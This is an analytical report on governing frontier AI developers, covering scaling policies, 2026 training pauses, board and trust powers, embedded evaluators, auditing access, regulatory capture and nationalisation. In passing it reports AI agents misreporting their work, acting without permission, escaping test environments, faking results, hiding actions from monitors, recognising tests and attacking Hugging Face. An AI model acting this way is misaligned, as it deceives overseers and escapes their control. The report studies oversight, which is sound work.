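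In February 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its safety staff warned chief executive Dario Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The threshold was whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, and rivals were rushing to release their own models, but he ordered more tests. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

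The framework worked as intended and caused a delay of a few days. The case can't show what Anthropic would have done if the tests had had the opposite result and adequate safeguards had been six months away.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. The first two concern known and novel chemical or biological weapons. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage the organisations that rely on them. A model crosses the fourth if it can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times their cost. The company also counts it as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

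METR's November finding that speed had roughly doubled, mostly thanks to AI's help, comes close to that last description. Anthropic decides whether it meets the description. The company would have reasonable arguments for saying no, but its own obligations depend on the answer.

For each threshold, Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, when AI can automate AI research, it thinks every frontier developer should be able to show that even a hostile state couldn't steal its weights and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research and detailed monitoring of its AI development, but it doesn't guarantee that it will meet that standard.

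OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, ranks dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down: preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the Critical level in hacking, and the attack on Hugging Face.

### Who can overrule the executives

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's regular risk reports and decide what they mean for training and release, so Amodei helps judge whether his own company's models are safe enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. Both must approve a report in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models would pose anyway.

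Anthropic's employees are a further check. At least 200 of them receive the full risk reports, and staff can report broken rules anonymously. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

The trust has more formal power than the staff. It can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its special share gives the trustees no financial interest. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust picks three of the seven directors, while other shareholders, dominated by the founders, pick three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can also overrule the trust if employees support them. The trust could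 therefore restrain Amodei if his co-founders were divided, but would find it much harder to restrain all seven founders if they agreed.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and makes recommendations, executives decide, and the board can reverse their decision. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit foundation has had the right to appoint the company's directors. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

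Formal powers may be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him but could not run the company without its employees.

### Profit and the share offerings

A long-standing objection to self-regulation is that a company will not give up much profit for other people's safety. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 makes this objection more pressing. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI was also preparing to list, at a value of up to $1 trillion. When Anthropic filed its papers in June, Garfinkle's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026) described the two companies as racing to go public.

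Anthropic replies that its ownership structure protects it from impatient shareholders. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Outside investors can't outvote them even if they buy every ordinary share on the market. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh the public interest against profit.

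That structure stops investors from ordering the founders to go faster, but investors can still sell, and Anthropic needs money. thezvi estimates that the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion on hand. In his reading of the prospectus, it also expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve AI. After telling investors that, Anthropic would find it hard to hold back for long.

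The founders have large stakes too. Amodei's 245 million shares were worth about $24 billion at the 30 November price. He and the other founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens the financial motive but not the ambition to win. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when serving the public is costly.

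So far, investors have not punished caution. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced his delay. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and the company had already told investors about a delay in October.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

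Both companies held something back in 2026 without a law that required it.

| When | What the company held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: part of the training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Securing research systems and improving monitoring |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Gathering more evidence of alignment |
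| September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Deception and exceeding its instructions |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days | Slowing recursive self-improvement |

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

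OpenAI used its August pause to strengthen security, test its own systems by attacking them and expand monitoring, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. It continued smaller training runs. The pause was a sensible response, but it came after a serious failure and was short. OpenAI wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the largest run ten days after announcing the pause.

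Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger step. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it would go ahead with tasks without asking permission.

This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that OpenAI will sacrifice profit. Customers don't want a model that lies to them about its work, and Altman attributed the decision to the normal course of business. The predecessor was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell. It also plans to build later models on the same base.

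A shortage of computing power may also have lowered the financial cost of caution. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because demand for Astra was straining its capacity. Training less would leave more chips for paying customers. There is no evidence that this was the motive, but the possibility makes the pauses harder to interpret.

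Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by self-interest. Amodei says that no incident caused it, and a lead of a few months is worth a lot of money. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that dozens of the staff who make models more capable had already moved to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. That number is hard to assess without knowing how serious the problems were, but moving senior staff is a real sacrifice.

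The 14-day wait is a smaller concession. If a company finished a new frontier model every three months, the wait would remove roughly 15 per cent of the time in which each model could speed up work on the next. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would remove between two-thirds and nearly all of that time. During the 14 days, Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work, which gives that work a slight head start. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them at any time.

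### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The first version said this could mean pausing training. In February 2026 the company removed the requirement. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

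Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do useful safety research. That could well happen. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before the pledge had become impossible to keep.

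Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if it lacks a strong argument that the danger is under control. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and it ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because the leading developers are so close together, the promise may almost never apply.

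Critics took the change as proof that company pledges are worthless. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The episode also illustrates a wider objection, that a company can rewrite its own rules when they work against its interests. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

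Karnofsky had answered this objection in advance. He compared early safety frameworks to the first release of a software product, which a company puts out rough and then improves. He argued that the rules could take decades to mature, so critics should welcome frequent revisions rather than wait. This is a fair defence of changing a test that measures the wrong thing, but a poor one of removing the main penalty for failing the test, as happened in February.

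Anthropic can point out that it reserved the right to change the policy, and that the November delays came after it dropped the pledge. A company can evidently be careful without a binding promise. But outsiders and rivals could plan around the promise, and now they have to guess what Amodei will do.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have few ways to check whether a company follows its own rules. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages removed, for instance to protect trade secrets. Its policy requires an outside review only if the company concludes that its models have crossed the automated-research threshold and important information is missing from the public version. The trust can also request a review.

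When a review does take place, the conditions are fairly good. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see nearly everything, and they can publish their criticism. But Anthropic selects them, subject to the trust's approval, and they cannot stop a release. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

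State law helps less than one might expect, because the safety plan that California can enforce under SB 53 doesn't have to be the company's best-known one. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law, in addition to its scaling policy.

Anthropic and OpenAI reply that they are letting in embedded evaluators. This could answer much of the objection, because evaluators inside a company could confirm that a pause or a 14-day wait actually happened. thezvi complains that neither company has yet given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

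### The companies' own doubts

Employees asked for a slower pace before Amodei did. In July 2026, staff at AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used the same phrase for the goal of his September essay and linked to the letter's website. Staff have influence because they are hard to replace, as Altman's return in 2023 showed. But they supported the chief executive against the board then, and employees who own shares lose money if a delay goes badly.

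Executives now say that voluntary action is not enough. In his November essay, as quoted by thezvi, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic says in its policy that outside bodies with authority over every frontier developer are the best way to carry out its recommendations. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

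These statements are partly self-interested. A rule that binds everyone would let a careful company slow down without falling behind, and it might burden smaller competitors more. The statements may still be right, and the race models support them.

The companies are also trying to coordinate without waiting for a law. Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI might join rivals in a voluntary pause, although Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, probably because antitrust law restricts competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

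## Oversight by outside inspectors and regulators

A company that delays its own model can also cancel the delay. External oversight, meaning checks on developers by people they don't control, limits that freedom or at least makes public when a company uses it. Most external oversight today is inspection, in which outsiders examine a model and write up what they find, and the company decides what to do about it.

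Amodei wants regulators who can also stop a model. He called for a stronger policy in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests, whereas Trump's order had only invited companies to cooperate. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he used the Federal Aviation Administration as his example because aircraft must pass technical inspections before they carry passengers.

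### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies only. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, summarises its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. It would also report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
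3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside assessors access similar to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work could continue throughout.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety.

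Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds a year in which one model helps to build the next, while Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow 26. But the wait doesn't limit the size of each improvement, so it wouldn't prevent a few very large jumps. The fifth principle is meant to deal with those, but Amodei proposes no thresholds.

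Some critics think all this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts expect the proposal won't stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Casar repeated his call for a ban. thezvi complains that a duty to test would change little unless a bad result had consequences, because the big developers already test their models before release. He is right, so the power to block a model is the most important of the proposals. Without that power, the law would mostly require careful companies to do what they do now.

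### One model from plan to release

If a developer wants to build a successor to its best model in a country that has adopted these principles, the regulator first has to establish whether the law covers the company. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

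The developer then submits its first risk assessment. The model doesn't exist yet, so the inspector examines the computers that will hold its weights, the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and the previous model's test results. If the weights would be easy to steal, the regulator could refuse to let training start.

When training ends, the developer makes a second assessment before its own staff use the model. If it finishes a much more capable model on 1 March, it can't use that model to make the next one more capable until 30 April if the wait is 60 days, or 30 May if it is 90. It can use the model for safety research as soon as it has approved it for internal use. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish safety research from work on capabilities, although many techniques serve both purposes.

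During the waiting period, testers might ask the model for help with steps towards a biological weapon, first with its safeguards off to find out what it knows, and then with them on to find out what a determined user could get. To test for loss of control, they might give an agent a task on a simulated company network and check whether it breaks out or hides what it has done. Somebody has to decide which scores on these tests are too high, and Amodei would give that job to a qualified agency, such as the federal centre that already tests models.

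A company that thinks the agency is wrong needs a way to appeal. Anthropic's draft bill of October would make the government persuade a federal judge before it could block anything. Under American banking law, a supervisor can instead issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately, and the bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend it. The banking procedure suits dangerous models better, because a company loses sales if its model is wrongly blocked for two weeks, but a wrongly released model could do damage that no court can reverse. The company would still get a prompt hearing, which Anthropic did not get in June, when it had 90 minutes to comply with the export order.

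### How much an inspector needs to see

The computer scientist Stephen Casper and his colleagues describe three kinds of access for auditors in "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send a model questions and read the answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights and the model's internal calculations, and retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documents and the results of the company's own tests.

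They argue that auditors will miss too much if they can only ask a model questions. For example, an auditor who wants to know what a model could tell a terrorist would have to find a jailbreak, and failing to find one might only mean that she didn't try hard enough. If she can retrain the model, she can remove its refusals and measure its knowledge directly, which gives her a better idea of the worst case.

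METR's reviews have relied heavily on documents and conversations. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR read a draft of the company's internal review and five passages left out of the public report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

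That is enough to find weak arguments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, sums up one METR review as questioning the company's methodology while agreeing that the risk was low. But a reviewer who relies on the company for facts can't easily catch it lying. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. An investigator can describe such behaviour without the training data, but may never learn what caused it.

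Anna August, an AI auditor, found while reviewing a university's chatbot that it had been opening students' personal records to answer questions about the academic calendar. The engineers fixed the fault, but nobody kept an official record of it. August proposes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that developers register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline and open their testing environments to auditors. Access to testing environments matters most for frontier AI, because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test and an audit of released products would not have covered it.

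Wider access increases the risk that inspectors will leak secrets or lose them to thieves. METR disclosed in its *Updates* in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An inspector who held a copy of a frontier model's weights would be a much more attractive target, so working on the developer's own machines is safer.

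### Four designs

| Design | Who picks the inspector | What the inspector sees | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The government | What the developer agrees to provide | Only the developer, unless another law applies |
| Licensed private auditor | Usually the developer, from those the state has approved | What the law and the contract require | Depends on the law |
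| Embedded evaluator | So far, the developer | Nearly what an employee sees | Only the developer |
| Licence before training | The regulator | The plan, the security and earlier models | The regulator |

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models by agreement with their developers. They can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that private testers lack, and they don't depend on developers' fees. But a developer can refuse to cooperate, or hand over a model too late for a proper test.

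The California congressman Sam Liccardo wants to give CAISI more influence without giving it a veto. Under his bill, CAISI would define the industry's best practice for each kind of risk and identify which models meet it. The developers of those models would be protected from liability under state law for that risk. The standard could rise as companies improve, without a new law each time. But the best practice in a careless industry may still be careless, and people harmed by a certified model would lose a legal claim they have now.

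Illinois's SB 315 and two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, rely on private auditors. SB 813 would set up independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state approves to check AI models. An early version would also have given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. The legislature moved the scheme forward in 2026, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Private firms can pay salaries that a government can't, which would help with the shortage of inspectors. But they also need customers, and an auditor known for failing models may struggle to attract them.

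Requiring a licence before training is the most far-reaching form of oversight. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes close to this by considering rules on when anyone in the United States may develop AI above a given level of capability. Such rules could prevent a dangerous model from being built, so they would work even against one that would do its damage inside the company. But the regulator would have to decide before there was a model to test, when it had the least evidence. At that stage it can judge security much better than alignment, so a licence based on good security would be easier to defend than one based on predictions of how the model will behave.

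Fist, Khan and colleagues make a more cautious proposal in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would specify in advance when automated AI research becomes a severe risk, and would encourage companies that passed that point to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. This would interfere less than a licence, but it might not persuade a company that expected to win the race within months.

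### Embedded evaluation since September

Outside evaluators had very little access until recently. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access over the next year, according to a 2024 post titled *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. The two companies' promises of September 2026 began to change that.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had moved into its offices. They have company laptops and access to roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and they can publish without the company's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work. METR can then describe the kind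 of information removed and say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that does narrow biosafety reviews, needs permission to publish its results.

These terms are much better than those of METR's earlier work. METR's report of 5 November on the speed of Anthropic's progress came from a separate project, in which the company could redact anything that wasn't public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His fear of helping competitors is a poor reason to keep a research method from a regulator, though it is a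 fair reason to keep it from the public.

OpenAI tried embedded evaluation before it made its promise. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, with an escort, and found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they did not verify this.

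The pilot is the clearest evidence that embedded evaluators are useful, since two people found serious faults in three weeks that OpenAI had missed. It also shows their limits when they have no right to return, because nobody outside OpenAI can be sure that the fixes worked. It is too early to judge the embedded team at Anthropic. None of the publications METR listed up to 5 November is attributed to that team, and the public does not yet know what happens when the team disagrees with the company about something expensive.

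### Where inspection fails

There are too few inspectors. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which is a lot for a non-profit but less than a thousandth of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its share offering. Lorica thinks government agencies will also struggle to hire enough experts. A levy on frontier companies could provide money to help with that.

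The companies also decide what inspectors see. Any company participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose its investigators and could redact their report. The investigators still published details that badly embarrassed OpenAI, so a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was too harsh on them in objecting that nobody in any other industry would call such a report independent. But they could report only what they had seen, and in a letter to OpenAI on the website Capitol Releases (2026), a senator asks whether the company had withheld anything from them.

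Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compares the case to an air crash, after which the public would be furious if the manufacturer limited the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) concludes from this that a regulator should be able to compel companies to hand over evidence. There seems to be no good objection to this power, since it wouldn't delay any model and would matter only after something had gone wrong.

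Payment from the inspected company can corrupt an audit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments. Lorica would rather copy Underwriters Laboratories, which has long used independent standards to test how products fail. But Underwriters Laboratories also charges the manufacturers, so payment by the inspected company doesn't always corrupt the audit. It does much more harm when the company can shop around for a lenient auditor or standard. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges free access and computing credits from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An evaluator that depends on this kind of support risks losing it by offending the company that provides it.

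Even an honest inspector with full access can miss a fault. A model that misbehaves in 1 of every 100 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 test runs without a failure. If it were then used a million times a day, it would misbehave 10,000 times daily. More test runs would solve that problem, but they won't help if the model can tell a test from real use. In one OpenAI safety test, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI found that Astra had begun to recognise when researchers were studying it and to adjust its explanations, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The improvement might therefore be partly real and partly an effect of the test.

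Inspectors can make tests more realistic and watch how models behave in actual use. Access to a model's internals may also help, because researchers can sometimes use them to detect whether the model is treating a situation as a test. None of these methods is reliable enough yet to justify releasing a dangerous model because it passed its tests.

Rules can also fail because their terms are vague. The wait Amodei proposed would apply whenever a model was much more capable than the last one, even well before full recursive self-improvement, so the law would need a measure of "much more capable". OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and Amodei welcomed this as a step towards such a measure. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at its tasks without improving its text predictions, so a rule based on perplexity alone could miss a large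 advance.

Companies may also interpret vague terms in their own favour. In Europe, the duty to report serious incidents depends on an unclear definition. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report one 2026 incident and hasn't said whether it reported another. Anthropic could likewise interpret its own threshold for faster AI research in its favour. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed that threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

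Lorica discusses another proposal, which would keep a new model out of internal research until the public had used it for three to nine months. He doubts that public use would reveal much about the danger of giving a model access to a company's research tools. Amodei's shorter wait makes more sense if inspectors use the time to test for that danger.

### Bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful mostly for showing how the two arrangements differ. A bank can't choose or dismiss individual examiners, who have a legal right to inspect its records and can order it to change its practices. Senior examiners must wait a year after leaving before working for a bank they supervised.

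American banks can change supervisors by switching to a different kind of charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision. The main supervisor of national banks is funded by fees from those banks, so it loses that income when a bank leaves. Since 2010, federal law has restricted such switches by banks under serious enforcement orders. A single regulator for all frontier AI companies would prevent them from switching in this way.

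Examiners get wide access partly because they keep their findings confidential. METR has a stronger right to publish its findings than examiners do, but a weaker right of access. An AI law could combine wide access with public reporting by giving the regulator a full report and the public a shorter version.

Oversight can also fail because regulators find serious problems but act too slowly. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, examiners had already identified serious weaknesses in how it managed its risks. The Federal Reserve's own review found 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The examiners had access, expertise and legal power, but their superiors were too slow to use that power. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake, especially if the company was popular, profitable and ahead of China. One remedy is to automatically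 bar a company from starting its next training run while a serious finding remains open past its deadline.

Bank supervisors have seen hundreds of banks fail and know roughly how much capital a safe bank needs. AI inspectors have no such record, so their first standards will be partly guesswork, and the law should make those standards easy to revise.

### The "safety cartel"

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, fears this is about to happen with AI, and told Tom's Hardware that governments shouldn't let AI companies "form a safety cartel". He thinks many people at OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely believe what they say about safety. But both companies spend enormous sums while cheaper open-weight models are catching up. Mozilla estimated in September that the best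 open models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies began asking for a slower pace just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices.

The timing is weak evidence, because 2026 was also the year their agents broke into other companies' systems. A company can profit from a good rule, as locksmiths do when the law requires locks on pharmacies. Von Thun himself wants oversight. He points to the EU's AI Act, which requires tests and incident reports for the most capable models, and objects to companies deciding what counts as safe.

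Some of Amodei's proposals would restrict the leading company most. If nobody may go beyond a certain capability without better safeguards, the company in front has to stop first and its rivals can catch up. The 60 to 90 day wait also applies to whoever has just trained a much more capable model. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for either. Rivals in China would gain less, since Amodei would combine the proposals with chip export controls and limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres. The proposals might be harder on developers of open models, who can't take a model back if a regulator withdraws approval. That could be justified if the model was dangerous, but an established seller of closed models would still benefit.

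A legislator can learn more from the text of a proposal than from guesses about motives. It matters whether the duties depend on how dangerous a model is or on whether its developer sells access or gives the weights away. Anthropic's June framework has size limits that would spare small companies, which is a point in its favour. It also matters who writes the standards and picks the testers. The White House Accord lets its signatories do both, which is close to what von Thun fears. Fist and colleagues add that a rule shouldn't put more cautious developers at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few companies.

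Another sign is what a company gets in return for complying. A company benefits from rules that cancel stricter state laws or protect it from lawsuits, even if inspectors never visit. OpenAI's June proposal looks worse on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified the pre-emption of state law far more fully than the thresholds, the measurements or the institutions that would carry out assessments.

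Anthropic has proposed both weaker and stronger oversight. Its October draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a model, according to thezvi, who wasn't sure the bill was better than passing nothing. In an essay a month later, Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for a federal minimum that states could exceed and for companies to remain liable. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says Anthropic still lobbies for minimal oversight, regardless of what Amodei writes. If Bullock is right, the essay is a poor guide to what the company will support in Congress. Congress could still adopt the waiting period and the power to block models without overriding state law.

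## State ownership and joint international development

Even when a regulator can block a model, a private company still hires the researchers, chooses what they build and keeps the profits. Governments could take over some or all of these roles, alone or jointly. The mildest option is to buy more from the companies, and the most drastic is to merge them into one national project.

### From contracts to a national project

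| Form of control | Who hires the staff | Who sees the work | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | The company | The company, plus officials for the work they buy | The company; the government can only stop buying |
| Security rules | The company, from people the government clears | The company and government security staff | The company, or the government if the company breaks the rules |
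| Part-ownership | The company | The company and any directors the state appoints | Whoever holds the votes, which may not be the state |
| Nationalised company | Managers the government appoints | Those managers and the officials above them | The government |
| Single national project | The project's head, from people with clearance | A small group with clearance | The project's head and the president |

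A contract gives the state the least control. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate an Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. These sums are too small to change what such companies build, and the companies can refuse the work. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over its objections to uses connected with autonomous weapons and surveillance. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that the courts have since found the resulting supply-chain-risk label unlawful.

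Security rules would mostly affect hiring. If everyone who worked on a frontier model needed a government clearance, companies could lose many of their foreign researchers.

Senator Sanders wants the government to take half the stock of the major AI companies and put it into a fund for the American people, according to Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026). But shares bring control only if they carry votes. The columnist Harold Meyerson lists Intel and U.S. Steel among the companies in which the Trump administration has taken a stake. The government owns about a tenth of Intel but has agreed to vote mostly with the board. At U.S. Steel, a single "golden share" lets it veto plant closures. At Anthropic, even half the ordinary shares wouldn't give the government control, because the founders' special share would still outvote them on general matters. Sanders's plan would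 spread the profits from AI more widely, but a golden share with a veto over dangerous releases would do more for safety and cost far less.

A state that relied on AI dividends for revenue would also have a financial reason to want fast growth. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) raises the more basic objection that AI is designed to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a new owner would not change this.

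Governments sometimes nationalise a company because it is failing. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that a public owner could align the companies' models with democratic values instead of profit. Anthropic's share offering succeeded three months after they wrote, so investors have not rejected the company so far.

### Two opposite reasons for a takeover

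Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he likens letting a start-up develop superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He writes that the AI companies might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture that works for the Pentagon much as Boeing does, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site and trillions of dollars from Congress.

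Aschenbrenner thinks private companies probably can't protect their weights from Chinese intelligence, because that would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of the data centres. He also thinks an elected government should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and he doubts that regulation could keep up with rapid recursive self-improvement. For example, alignment tests on a new system might be ambiguous, making a three-month delay prudent, while spies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Somebody would have to decide within days whether to wait. Aschenbrenner wants that person to belong to a chain of command, although he is not confident the government would be competent.

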